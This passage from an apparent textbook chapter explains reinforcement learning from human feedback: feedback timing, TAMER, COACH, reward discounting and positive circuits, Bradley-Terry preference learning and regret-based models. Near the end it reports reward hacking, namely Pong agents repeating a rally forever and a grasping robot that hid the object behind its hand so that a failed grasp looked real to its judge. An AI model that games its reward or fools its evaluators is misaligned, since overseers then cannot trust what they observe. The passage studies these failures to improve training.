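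When an update was harmful overall, participants who watched both policies in the situation they had just corrected chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time. Those who watched them in a situation where the policies' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Yet the first group agreed more strongly that the demonstration had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. A designer who relied on these ratings would therefore have favoured the less informative display.

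### When to ask for feedback

Sophie's players decided when to send a reward. Many later systems instead prompt people for feedback at set moments. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on robots that learn from the people they work with, then compared the two approaches at the German Aerospace Center.

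Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 for their review and included 20 publications. Each had to involve real participants and measure both how people affected the robot and how the robot affected them. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Eight counted how much feedback people gave, but only one examined its timing. Perceived safety and trust each appeared in a single study, although many of these robots move close to people. They also found that human feedback alone could not produce a robot that performed well, so developers often trained it in simulation first and used people's feedback to refine the result.

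Their own experiment took place in virtual reality. Participants sorted objects at a workstation while a humanoid robot delivered and removed crates, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or thumbs down. One group could open the question at any time by pressing a button, while the other saw it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. After a session of up to 15 minutes, everyone completed questionnaires on how safe and in control they had felt and how much mental effort the work had taken. Of the 48 people who finished, 44 had given feedback and were included in the analysis, 23 from the group that chose when to answer and 21 from the prompted group.

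The prompted group gave more feedback, an average of 9.22 answers per person against 5.24. Its answers were also more positive, with 93% thumbs up against 78%. The experiment found no credible difference in mental effort or in the time spent on each answer.

Among people who chose when to give feedback, those who reported feeling safer in the questionnaire gave a larger share of thumbs up. In the prompted group, this share hardly varied with how safe people had felt. In Coroiu and colleagues' statistical model, an increase of one unit in perceived safety multiplied the odds of a thumbs up by about 2.9 in the first group and about 1.07 in the prompted group. The estimated difference between the two slopes on the log-odds scale is 1.0, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so it could be large or quite small.

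A robot trained on the prompted answers would have more data, but the data would contain little sign that some people felt unsafe. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that a person answering a prompt judges what has just happened, which may have been harmless, rather than the earlier event that worried them.

They also conclude that unprompted feedback is more sensitive to physical danger, measured by how soon the robot would have collided with someone on its current course. Their estimates do not support this. As the danger to the participant rose, thumbs up became slightly less common in the prompted group and slightly more common in the unprompted group, and the credible interval for the difference includes zero.

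The design may also have made the prompted answers look worse than they otherwise would. Each prompt coincided with the completion of a delivery, when people may be inclined to approve. The robots stopped automatically within one metre of anyone else, so the distance was always "sufficient" in the sense that nobody collided. The participants were a convenience sample recruited inside the research institute. The study measured how well the answers reflected people's feelings. The game engine controlled all movement, so no robot learned from the feedback, and whether the answers would train a safer robot remains untested.

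### Nine decisions for the interface designer

Metz and colleagues distinguish nine dimensions of feedback, including timing, which they call *engagement*. The table describes the original Sophie's Kitchen and the virtual-reality experiment on all nine.

| Dimension | What the designer decides | Sophie's Kitchen | Virtual-reality experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether people evaluate, instruct, describe or react without intending to teach | Evaluate, though many players tried to instruct | Evaluate |
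| Expression | Explicit input or signals that need interpretation | Explicit, by mouse | Explicit, by button |
| Engagement | People volunteer feedback or the system asks | Volunteered | One group for each |
| Target relation | One behaviour judged alone or several compared | Alone | Alone |
| Content level | A particular event, a feature of behaviour, or the circumstances of the feedback | A particular event | One feature, distance |
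| Target actuality | Observed or imagined behaviour | Observed, though players also rewarded future actions | Observed |
| Temporal granularity | A single step, a segment, a whole attempt or behaviour in general | A single step | Left open by the question |
| Choice set size | Two options, several, or a continuous range | Any value from −1 to 1 | Two |
| Exclusivity | Human feedback alone or with other sources | Combined with the penalty for disasters | Human feedback alone |

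In Sophie's Kitchen, the problem was in the rows for intent and target actuality. The designers had provided a way to evaluate what the robot had done, and players used it to say what the robot should do. Adding a separate button for guidance solved much of it. A finer rating scale would not have, because it would still be unclear which action a rating referred to.

The decisions also affect one another. A thumbs up takes little effort but carries little information, so a robot needs many of them. That gives the designer a reason to prompt people often, but in the virtual-reality experiment prompting produced answers that were less informative about how safe people felt. The question also didn't specify a time span. Coroiu and colleagues compared each answer with the robot's movements in the five seconds before the question, but a participant might have had a longer period in mind.

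A learner should treat volunteered feedback, such as a chatbot's optional thumbs up or thumbs down, differently from feedback it requests. When feedback is voluntary, the learner also has to interpret silence, which may mean that people agree with what the robot is doing or are just busy. The experiment excluded four people who gave no feedback, but a robot in a real workshop would have to decide what their silence meant.

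Metz and colleagues expect volunteering to take more effort because people must watch for suitable moments. Coroiu and colleagues found no difference in effort, but with 44 participants they could easily have missed a small one.

### Signals that people give without trying

A designer could reduce the effort further by using signals that people produce anyway, such as eye movements, facial expressions or brain activity. These signals can arrive continuously and leave a person's hands free. But a program must first interpret them, and any mistakes the program makes become part of the reward.

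Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used the electrical response the brain produces when someone notices an error. A neural network used scalp electrode recordings to estimate the probability that the person had seen a mistake. The reward was 1 minus that probability, combined with ordinary rewards for completing the task and penalties for collisions. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and place it at a target without hitting the objects in between.

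Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signals and 54% with a detailed hand-written reward. It never succeeded with only the ordinary rewards and penalties. The network identified errors correctly in 70% to 90% of cases for most people, but for some it did barely better than chance.

However, nobody was watching this arm, because the signals were replayed from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched another robot. The result suggests that an agent can learn from a noisy error signal, but it doesn't show whether a person watching for hours would keep producing a useful one. Even a perfectly decoded error response would show only that something seemed wrong. Kim and colleagues want the arm to keep a comfortable distance from objects, but a person might react just as strongly to a sudden movement or an unexpected choice of object.

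Gaze is similarly ambiguous. Someone who looks at the bowl in Sophie's Kitchen may want the robot to pick it up, or may be checking whether it contains flour. A reader who looks at a word for a long time may find it important or may have trouble understanding it.

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) gave reward models for language-model answers information about gaze, including how long readers look at each word. This made the models more than 10% more accurate at predicting which answers people preferred. Recording real eye movements is expensive and raises privacy concerns, so instead of tracking the annotators' gaze, they used other models to predict from the text how people would read it. Such predictions can reflect how people read in general, but not what a particular annotator noticed or missed.

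## A model of the trainer's approval: TAMER

The learning algorithm in Sophie's Kitchen was designed to collect as much reward as possible, although players often meant their rewards as comments or advice. TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, instead uses the button presses to teach the agent to predict what its trainer will approve of, and the agent then does that. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), from the University of Texas at Austin, first tested the method on the puzzle game Tetris. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) then extended it to tasks that move too fast for a trainer to judge each action separately.

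### How the agent learns

The environment's own reward plays no part in TAMER. A TAMER agent has no built-in penalties like Sophie's, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has some function $H(s,a)$ in mind, the approval that action $a$ deserves in state $s$. The agent builds an estimate of it, $\hat H(s,a)$. At each step, the program does the following:

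1. It adds up the trainer's key presses since the previous step to get a number $h$, positive for approval and negative for disapproval.
2. If $h$ is not zero, it compares $h$ with the prediction for the action just judged and adjusts $\hat H$ to reduce the error.
3. It predicts the approval for every action available now and takes the one with the highest prediction.

$\hat H$ is therefore a reward model. The program fits it by ordinary supervised learning, using the judged actions as examples and the trainer's judgements as labels.

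In Tetris, pieces of different shapes fall onto a stack, and the player tries to complete horizontal lines, which then disappear. An action is the final placement of a piece, and $\hat H$ is a weighted sum of the changes $\Delta f_i$ that the placement makes to features of the board. After a judgement, each weight moves by

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\alpha\,(h-\hat H)\,\Delta f_i$$

In an invented example, suppose the only features are the number of holes in the stack and the number of completed lines. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.1. A piece leaves two holes when it lands, and the trainer presses the key for disapproval, so $h=-1$. The model had predicted 0, so the error is −1, and the weight for holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. For the next piece, the model predicts an approval of −0.2 for a placement that leaves one hole and 0 for one that leaves none, so the agent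 chooses the second. The new weight applies to every placement that leaves holes, so the trainer's judgment of a single placement also affects the agent's choices on boards it has never seen.

The program skips the update when the trainer presses nothing, because silence is ambiguous. If silence counted as zero, each unpunished hole would pull the weight from −0.2 back towards 0, and the agent would gradually forget what it had learned. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) had already met this problem in *Cobot*. Their program, in an online chat community, learned from 3,171 rewards and punishments that 254 users gave it over five months. The program's average reward fell during that time, partly because satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback.

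A TAMER agent usually relies on the trainer's disapproval, rather than random experiments, to make it try new actions. Disapproval lowers the approval the agent predicts for an action until it predicts more for another, which it then tries. This works as long as the trainer can recognise good behaviour. If the trainer doesn't know an action's value, the agent may never test it properly.

### Which action a key press refers to

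In Tetris, the agent places less than one piece per second, so a trainer can judge each placement before the next one. In Mountain Car, the other task in the 2009 experiments, a simulated car chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds. By the time the trainer presses a key to judge one action, the car has already taken another.

TAMER therefore divides the credit for each key press among recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Suppose each action lasts 0.15 seconds and one ends as the trainer presses the key. That action gets no credit, because it began too recently for the trainer to have reacted to it. The one before it began 0.30 seconds and ended 0.15 seconds before the key press. Only the part from 0.2 to 0.3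 seconds falls within the window, so it gets 0.1/0.4 = 25% of the credit. The two actions before that lie entirely within the window and get 37.5% each. The program then updates the weights as before, using the average of the actions' features, weighted by credit.

### Why it looks only one judgement ahead

TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent considers only the trainer's next judgement. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already looked ahead. Someone who approves of a Tetris placement has presumably considered how the next pieces will fit, so the agent does not need to add up future approvals.

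Adding them up can also do harm, because trainers tend to praise more than they criticise. Suppose a dog has to follow a short path to a house and stay out of the flower bed beside it. The trainer gives 1 point for each step along the path or out of the flower bed, −1 for a step into it, and 10 for entering the house, which ends the session. At the door, the dog can go in. It can also step into the flower bed, step out at the start of the path and take two steps back to the door, which earns −1, 1, 1 and 1. If it repeats this loop forever, its discounted return is

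$$\frac{-1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^4}$$

| Discount factor γ | Return from entering the house | Return from circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 49.2 |

A dog with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 never enters the house, although the trainer punished every step into the flower bed and gave the largest reward for going inside.

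Real trainers do reward dogs this way. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to rate single steps that virtual dogs took on a similar garden path, from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (treats). For 36 of them, the ratings around a six-step loop added up to more than zero. The average total was 1.2.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) call such loops *positive circuits*. They took approval models from 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents and had a reinforcement-learning algorithm maximise the predicted approval. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. But these people had trained agents with γ = 0, and might have rewarded a far-sighted agent more carefully. Knox and Stone therefore had other people train a robot in a grid world, using the γ being tested during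 the training itself. Success still became rarer as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 trainers gave rewards that contained at least one positive circuit.

The trap depends on the session ending at the goal. When Knox and Stone instead sent the robot back to the start, so that reaching the goal led to more reward, robots with γ = 0.99 did about as well as short-sighted ones. They had also learned something about the goal itself, because when Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with γ = 0.99 found another, while none with γ below 0.9 did. But each robot recalculated the value of all 30 positions about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. A version that concentrated its calculations on nearby positions did much worse.

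### Tetris, Mountain Car and bowling

Nine people trained Tetris agents in the 2009 experiments. After two practice runs, each trained a new agent for ten games. The table compares the results with other researchers' published scores for programs that learned from the game's own score.

| Method | Lines per game by game 3 | Lines per game at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
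| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | No learning yet | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | No learning yet | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | No learning yet | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone report anecdotally that a later version scored five to ten times as high, which would still be fewer than 700 lines.

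In their instructions to the trainers, Knox and Stone also suggested criticising more and praising less until the agent did what the trainer wanted, and then rewarding it heavily. People without this advice might have done worse.

In Mountain Car, the car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 attempts, using the first agent for practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learned from a penalty of 1 point per time step. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well over the first 3 attempts and another to do well over the first 20. On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than the first version throughout. They beat the second version for the first five attempts and were about equal to it after that. Agents trained by the five best trainers did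 better than either version, and those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen. Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER reaches a good policy sooner, but that well-tuned autonomous learners end up with a better one.

Both tasks gave the agent a short list of hand-chosen features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that predicts approval from the screen image, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The program stored each judgement along with the actions it might refer to, and learned from it repeatedly. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. Six of the agents outscored their trainers, who had played two games each. The original TAMER failed to learn the game from the screen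 image, as did two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms given the same 15 minutes.

Warnell and colleagues also had to change the assumed delay. Their trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, so a window from 0.2 to 4 seconds worked better than a distribution concentrated on quick reactions. The right delay depends on both the trainer's reaction time and how long the trainer needs to see whether an action was good.

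### What approval means

TAMER treats approval as a label on the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people judge an action against how the learner has been behaving. In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* expresses this comparison:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from $s$ onwards.

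MacGlashan and colleagues tested the idea with online participants, who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. In its first two attempts, the dog crossed the green squares, made a detour around them or took the shortest allowed route, depending on the participant's group. In the third attempt, every dog made the detour. The table shows the average feedback on the first step of that attempt, on a scale from −50 to 50. For comparison, it also gives the detour's advantage, using invented returns of 2, 6 and 10 for the three routes.

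| The dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 6 − 2 = 4 | 9.8 |
| Made the detour | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest allowed route | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 |

People approved of the same step after bad behaviour and disapproved of it otherwise, so they were not applying a fixed label. But the advantage doesn't fit the middle row, where it predicts neutral feedback but people's feedback was clearly negative. They may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of feedback. The experiment is good evidence that approval depends on the learner's past behaviour, and weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

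Ho and colleagues' work supports parts of both views. In their experiment with single steps, 17 of the 39 people rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones, as TAMER assumes. Another 17 mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog that gradually improved. Their rewards for correct steps shrank, as the advantage predicts, but stayed positive even when the dog made no mistakes and the advantage would have been zero. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), a larger follow-up, confirmed that people mainly use feedback to signal which behaviour they want. This is evidence against adding rewards up, but it doesn't settle whether the signal is a label or a comparison.

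MacGlashan and colleagues built their view into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It has no model of approval. Feedback $f$ changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

In TAMER, positive feedback can discourage an action if it is weaker than $\hat H$ predicts. Suppose $\hat H$ predicts 4 for staying still, after a burst of approval key presses, and 3.5 for moving forward. The agent stays still, and the trainer presses the approval key once. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction for staying still falls to 4 + 0.2 × (1 − 4) = 3.4. This is below 3.5, so the agent moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect consistently on a wheeled robot.

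They also taught the robot five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined separately trained parts. The test was limited because one of the researchers did all the training and used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit. Knox and Stone had already expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improved, and had chosen models that adapt to recent judgements.

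COACH also assumes that feedback equals the advantage, which may not hold for real trainers. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges under this assumption. But a trainer can only guess at the agent's policy by watching it, and the dog experiment suggests that people's feedback differs from the advantage in other ways too. Delayed feedback also remains a problem. MacGlashan and colleagues linked feedback to what the robot had done 0.2 seconds earlier, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports success with a delay of just over a second in another task.

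### The trainer has to keep watching

Both algorithms need someone to watch the agent as it learns and respond within seconds. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, acknowledge that TAMER's short-sightedness adds to this work, because the trainer has to micromanage the agent's behaviour instead of just rewarding it for reaching the goal. Once the agent has learned enough, it can carry on alone, but the trainer has to come back if it is to improve further.

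The Bowling trainers gave about 1,000 judgements in 15 minutes, more than one per second, which is manageable for a short session. But standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms train on 50 million steps or more of an Atari game. At Bowling's speed of about 20 steps per second, a trainer would have to watch for 29 days without a break. For training on that scale, people have to give feedback separately from the training, for example by judging recordings.

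## Learning a reward from comparisons: the simulated backflip

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, to do backflips by comparing short video clips of its movements. They made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practised for 70 hours of simulated time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the same method on eight standard robot tasks and seven Atari games. Unlike TAMER's trainers, the people giving feedback did not have to watch all the training.

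OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, includes a hand-written reward for the same backflip, which took the researchers two hours to write:

$$r=b\,(1+0.3\,h+0.1\,p+0.05\,v)$$

Here $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ the robot's height, $p$ a measure of how hard its joints are working and $v$ its backward speed. A robot trained on this formula also learned to flip, but OpenAI found its flip much less elegant. The formula has no term for the landing, but people comparing clips could take it into account. The comparison between the two flips is informal because the researchers themselves both gave the feedback for the backflip and judged the outcome.

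The basic idea dated from 2011, when Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag proposed that a robot could learn from an expert's rankings of its demonstrations. In the same year, Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues worked out how an agent could improve its policy from statements that one action is better than another. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's later work, which used simple tasks and hand-chosen features. They used neural networks instead of those features, and showed people short clips instead of the whole performances that Akrour's experts had judged. As a result, they collected about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

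### From choices to numbers

The steps of the general RLHF loop run in parallel here, so the agent keeps training while people compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, a person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the pair if the answer is "can't tell".

Christiano and colleagues chose this clip length by trial. Single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain point, the time they needed grew in proportion to clip length, so the researchers used clips of roughly the length at which that growth began.

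The reward model gives a number $\hat r$ to every step. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the sums of these numbers over clips A and B. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons, turns the sums into the probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If the sums are 3 and 1, the probability is 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Similarly, the difference between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

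The program trains the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*

$$-\sum_{(A,B)}\big[\mu_A\log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

where $\mu_A$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ for a tie, and $\mu_B=1-\mu_A$. In the example, a person who chooses A adds −log 0.88 = 0.13 to the loss, and one who chooses B adds −log 0.12 = 2.13. An unexpected answer therefore changes the network much more than an expected one.

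According to the formula, people almost never make mistakes when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the predicted probability in the example from 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05 = 0.84 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

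### What comparisons leave open

If the sums were 13 and 11 instead of 3 and 1, the difference would still be 2 and the probability still 0.88. If the network added the same constant to its reward for every step, the sums for two equally long clips would rise by the same amount, and nobody could detect the change from people's answers.

This matters when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to go straight to the goal. Adding 2 to every reward leaves all the comparisons the same, but the agent now earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

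In the 2017 experiments, the agent could not gain anything this way, because Christiano and colleagues had removed all variable-length episodes for another reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the task, and they wanted all such information to come from people. They also shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero, since the comparisons did not determine their level.

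Statisticians call a quantity *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data would leave several values possible. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much different kinds of feedback would reveal if people answered every question infinitely often and chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts:

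- If people compare stretches of behaviour of any length, including an empty one, their answers determine the reward for everything that can happen. Comparing one step with nothing at all reveals the constant that equal clips hide.
- If people compare only whole episodes from the start, the answers leave room for potential-based shaping, which does not change the best policy in that environment.

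These results depend on people making mistakes. Someone who always chooses the clip with the higher total reward reveals the order of the clips but not how far apart they are. An example from Knox and colleagues, with the numbers divided by ten, shows why the distance matters. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing is worth −1. If winning is worth 1.1, the gamble averages 0.05 and the agent should take it. If winning is worth 0.9, the gamble averages −0.05 and the agent should take the safe option. A perfectly consistent person ranks winning first, the safe option second and losing last in both cases, so their choices don't show whether the agent should gamble.

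A person who errs as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts would choose winning over the safe option 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, so with enough answers the program could tell the cases apart. The information about *how much* better one outcome is comes entirely from how often people get the comparison wrong. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of error do not carry this information. If people choose wrongly because they are tired, for instance, training will still fit the reward model as if the two clips were close in value.

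### Choosing which clips to show

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and used their average as the reward. They also used the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show people, because most pairs would add little to the reward model's training. The program considered about ten times as many pairs as it showed, and chose those on which the models' predictions varied most.

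A pair for which the models predict probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would be a good candidate, because an answer would show which model is wrong. If all three predict 0.5, the average is the same, but the program would skip the pair because every model rates the clips about equally good. Disagreement between the models is therefore a better criterion than how close the clips' scores are.

In practice, some tasks went better when the researchers replaced this selection with random choice. They call their criterion a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be to the learner.

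On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed the untrained robot moving at random. The program then requested comparisons less and less often, but continued throughout training so that people could judge new behaviour as it appeared.

### How well it worked

To test the method, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward, hid it from the agent and measured how much of it the agent earned. For comparison, they trained some agents directly on the true reward and others on synthetic labels, which a program produced by comparing the clips' true rewards without error.

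On the eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success.

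The Atari games were harder. The table shows how synthetic labels compared with the true reward.

| Game | Result with synthetic labels |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close to the true reward with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clear improvement, but never as good |
| Enduro | Little success, because the agent rarely passed another car by chance |

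People gave 5,500 comparisons per game. On most games, their labels worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues attributed the gap to mistakes, differences between contractors and the contractors' uneven pace. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

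On two tasks, people's labels worked better than the program's. In Enduro, a driving game, contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, so the agent had something to learn from before it managed to pass one. Training on their labels even beat training on the true reward with the same type of algorithm. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, human labels beat synthetic ones because the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

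The Ant result shows that some of the engineer's work had shifted to writing the instructions. For the standard Hopper task, the instructions were in effect a reward function in words: contractors had to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right, and use its height only to break ties. Contractors who judged Atari games had to play the game for five minutes beforehand. The backflip is a better example of a goal that nobody had written down in detail, but the researchers judged it themselves.

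Each human result also comes from a single training run, and on two of the eight robot tasks one of the researchers made the comparisons instead of the contractors. The findings about time and cost are more reliable. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took them between 30 minutes and five hours. For an Atari game, the labour would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

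The method failed when all the feedback came at the beginning. In Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same rally forever. The early clips showed only a beginner's play, and the reward model had learned only part of the goal from them. This was reward hacking with a learned reward, much like the boat circling in its lagoon. The labels were synthetic, so human error did not cause the failure. New comparisons during training can correct such a mistake, because people see the strange behaviour and reject it.

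### The hand that only seemed to grasp

That correction works only if people can see what is wrong. In another experiment, a person judged videos of a robot learning to grasp an object. According to OpenAI, the robot learned to put its hand in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on the video.

The reward model correctly predicted the person's answers, and the person answered honestly about what the video showed. More comparisons would have reinforced the reward model's high rating of the trick. Choosing clips by disagreement between models would not have helped once all their predictions matched. The "can't tell" button would not have helped either, because the person believed they could tell.

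The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera might also have worked. Both remedies belong to interface design, but the robot found the trick because reinforcement learning tries many behaviours and keeps whatever scores well, so explaining the case requires both fields. It would be wrong to say that the robot intended to deceive anyone, since nothing in its training distinguished a real grasp from one that looked real.

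A person comparing video clips cannot judge properties that the video doesn't show, such as the force in a robot's joints. The original rewards for the robot tasks included a penalty for using too much force, and Christiano and colleagues removed it from the benchmark for this reason. A robot trained for the real world might need such a penalty to avoid wearing out its motors, and an engineer would have to add it by hand or display the force on the screen.

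### Do people add up rewards?

The Bradley-Terry formula describes a person who totals the rewards in each clip and errs more often when the totals are close. In other fields this pattern of choice is known as a Boltzmann distribution. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that such models are too simple and that models of feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice can judge different things than an expert can, a doctor may be more careful with an AI system than someone using a phone assistant, and people's knowledge and energy change during a session.

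Their position paper has no new data and does not estimate how much better an agent would learn from such a model. They also admit that realistic models would probably make learning harder. Still, the single reward function in the 2017 method cannot represent lasting disagreement between people or changes in one person's preferences from one occasion to the next.

Knox and colleagues make a narrower objection that they could test. They doubt that people judge a clip only by the rewards collected in it. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits the wall. In another clip, a car escapes a nearly certain crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the crash falls outside the first clip. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

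Their alternative is that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Where chance plays no part, the regret of a clip with summed reward $R$ is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(R+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward that an agent can still collect from state $s$. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away from it.

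| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 |
| Best total from the end of the clip | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The summed rewards are equal, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. If regret replaces summed reward, the formula predicts that they will choose the first clip 98% of the time. Regret resembles the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain feedback on single actions, but it is measured against the best possible policy rather than the learner's current one.

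To see which account fits better, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. Because the researchers had taught everyone the true reward, they could calculate both the summed reward and the regret of every clip. They excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

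On these preferences, the summed-reward model had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The summed-reward model typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the choice people made, and the regret model about 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. For a given difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position than it started from, which supports the main point of the objection.

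Learning by regret led to near-optimal deliveries more often than learning by summed reward when the set of preferences was small, but both models reliably did so when it was large. The researchers had already collected extra comparisons to help the summed-reward model, because without them it had done worse than moving at random.

Regret has its own weaknesses. It assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which novices often can't. It also requires the program to recompute the best policy each time the reward estimate changes. An approximation made this manageable in the grid, but it is much harder for a robot or a video game.

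The 2017 contractors' judgments may also have fit the summed-reward model better than most people's would. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to count only events they saw in it. For the Atari games, they were not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. Anyone who followed these rules strictly would have preferred the car that had not yet hit the wall.

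### Why the simple model works anyway

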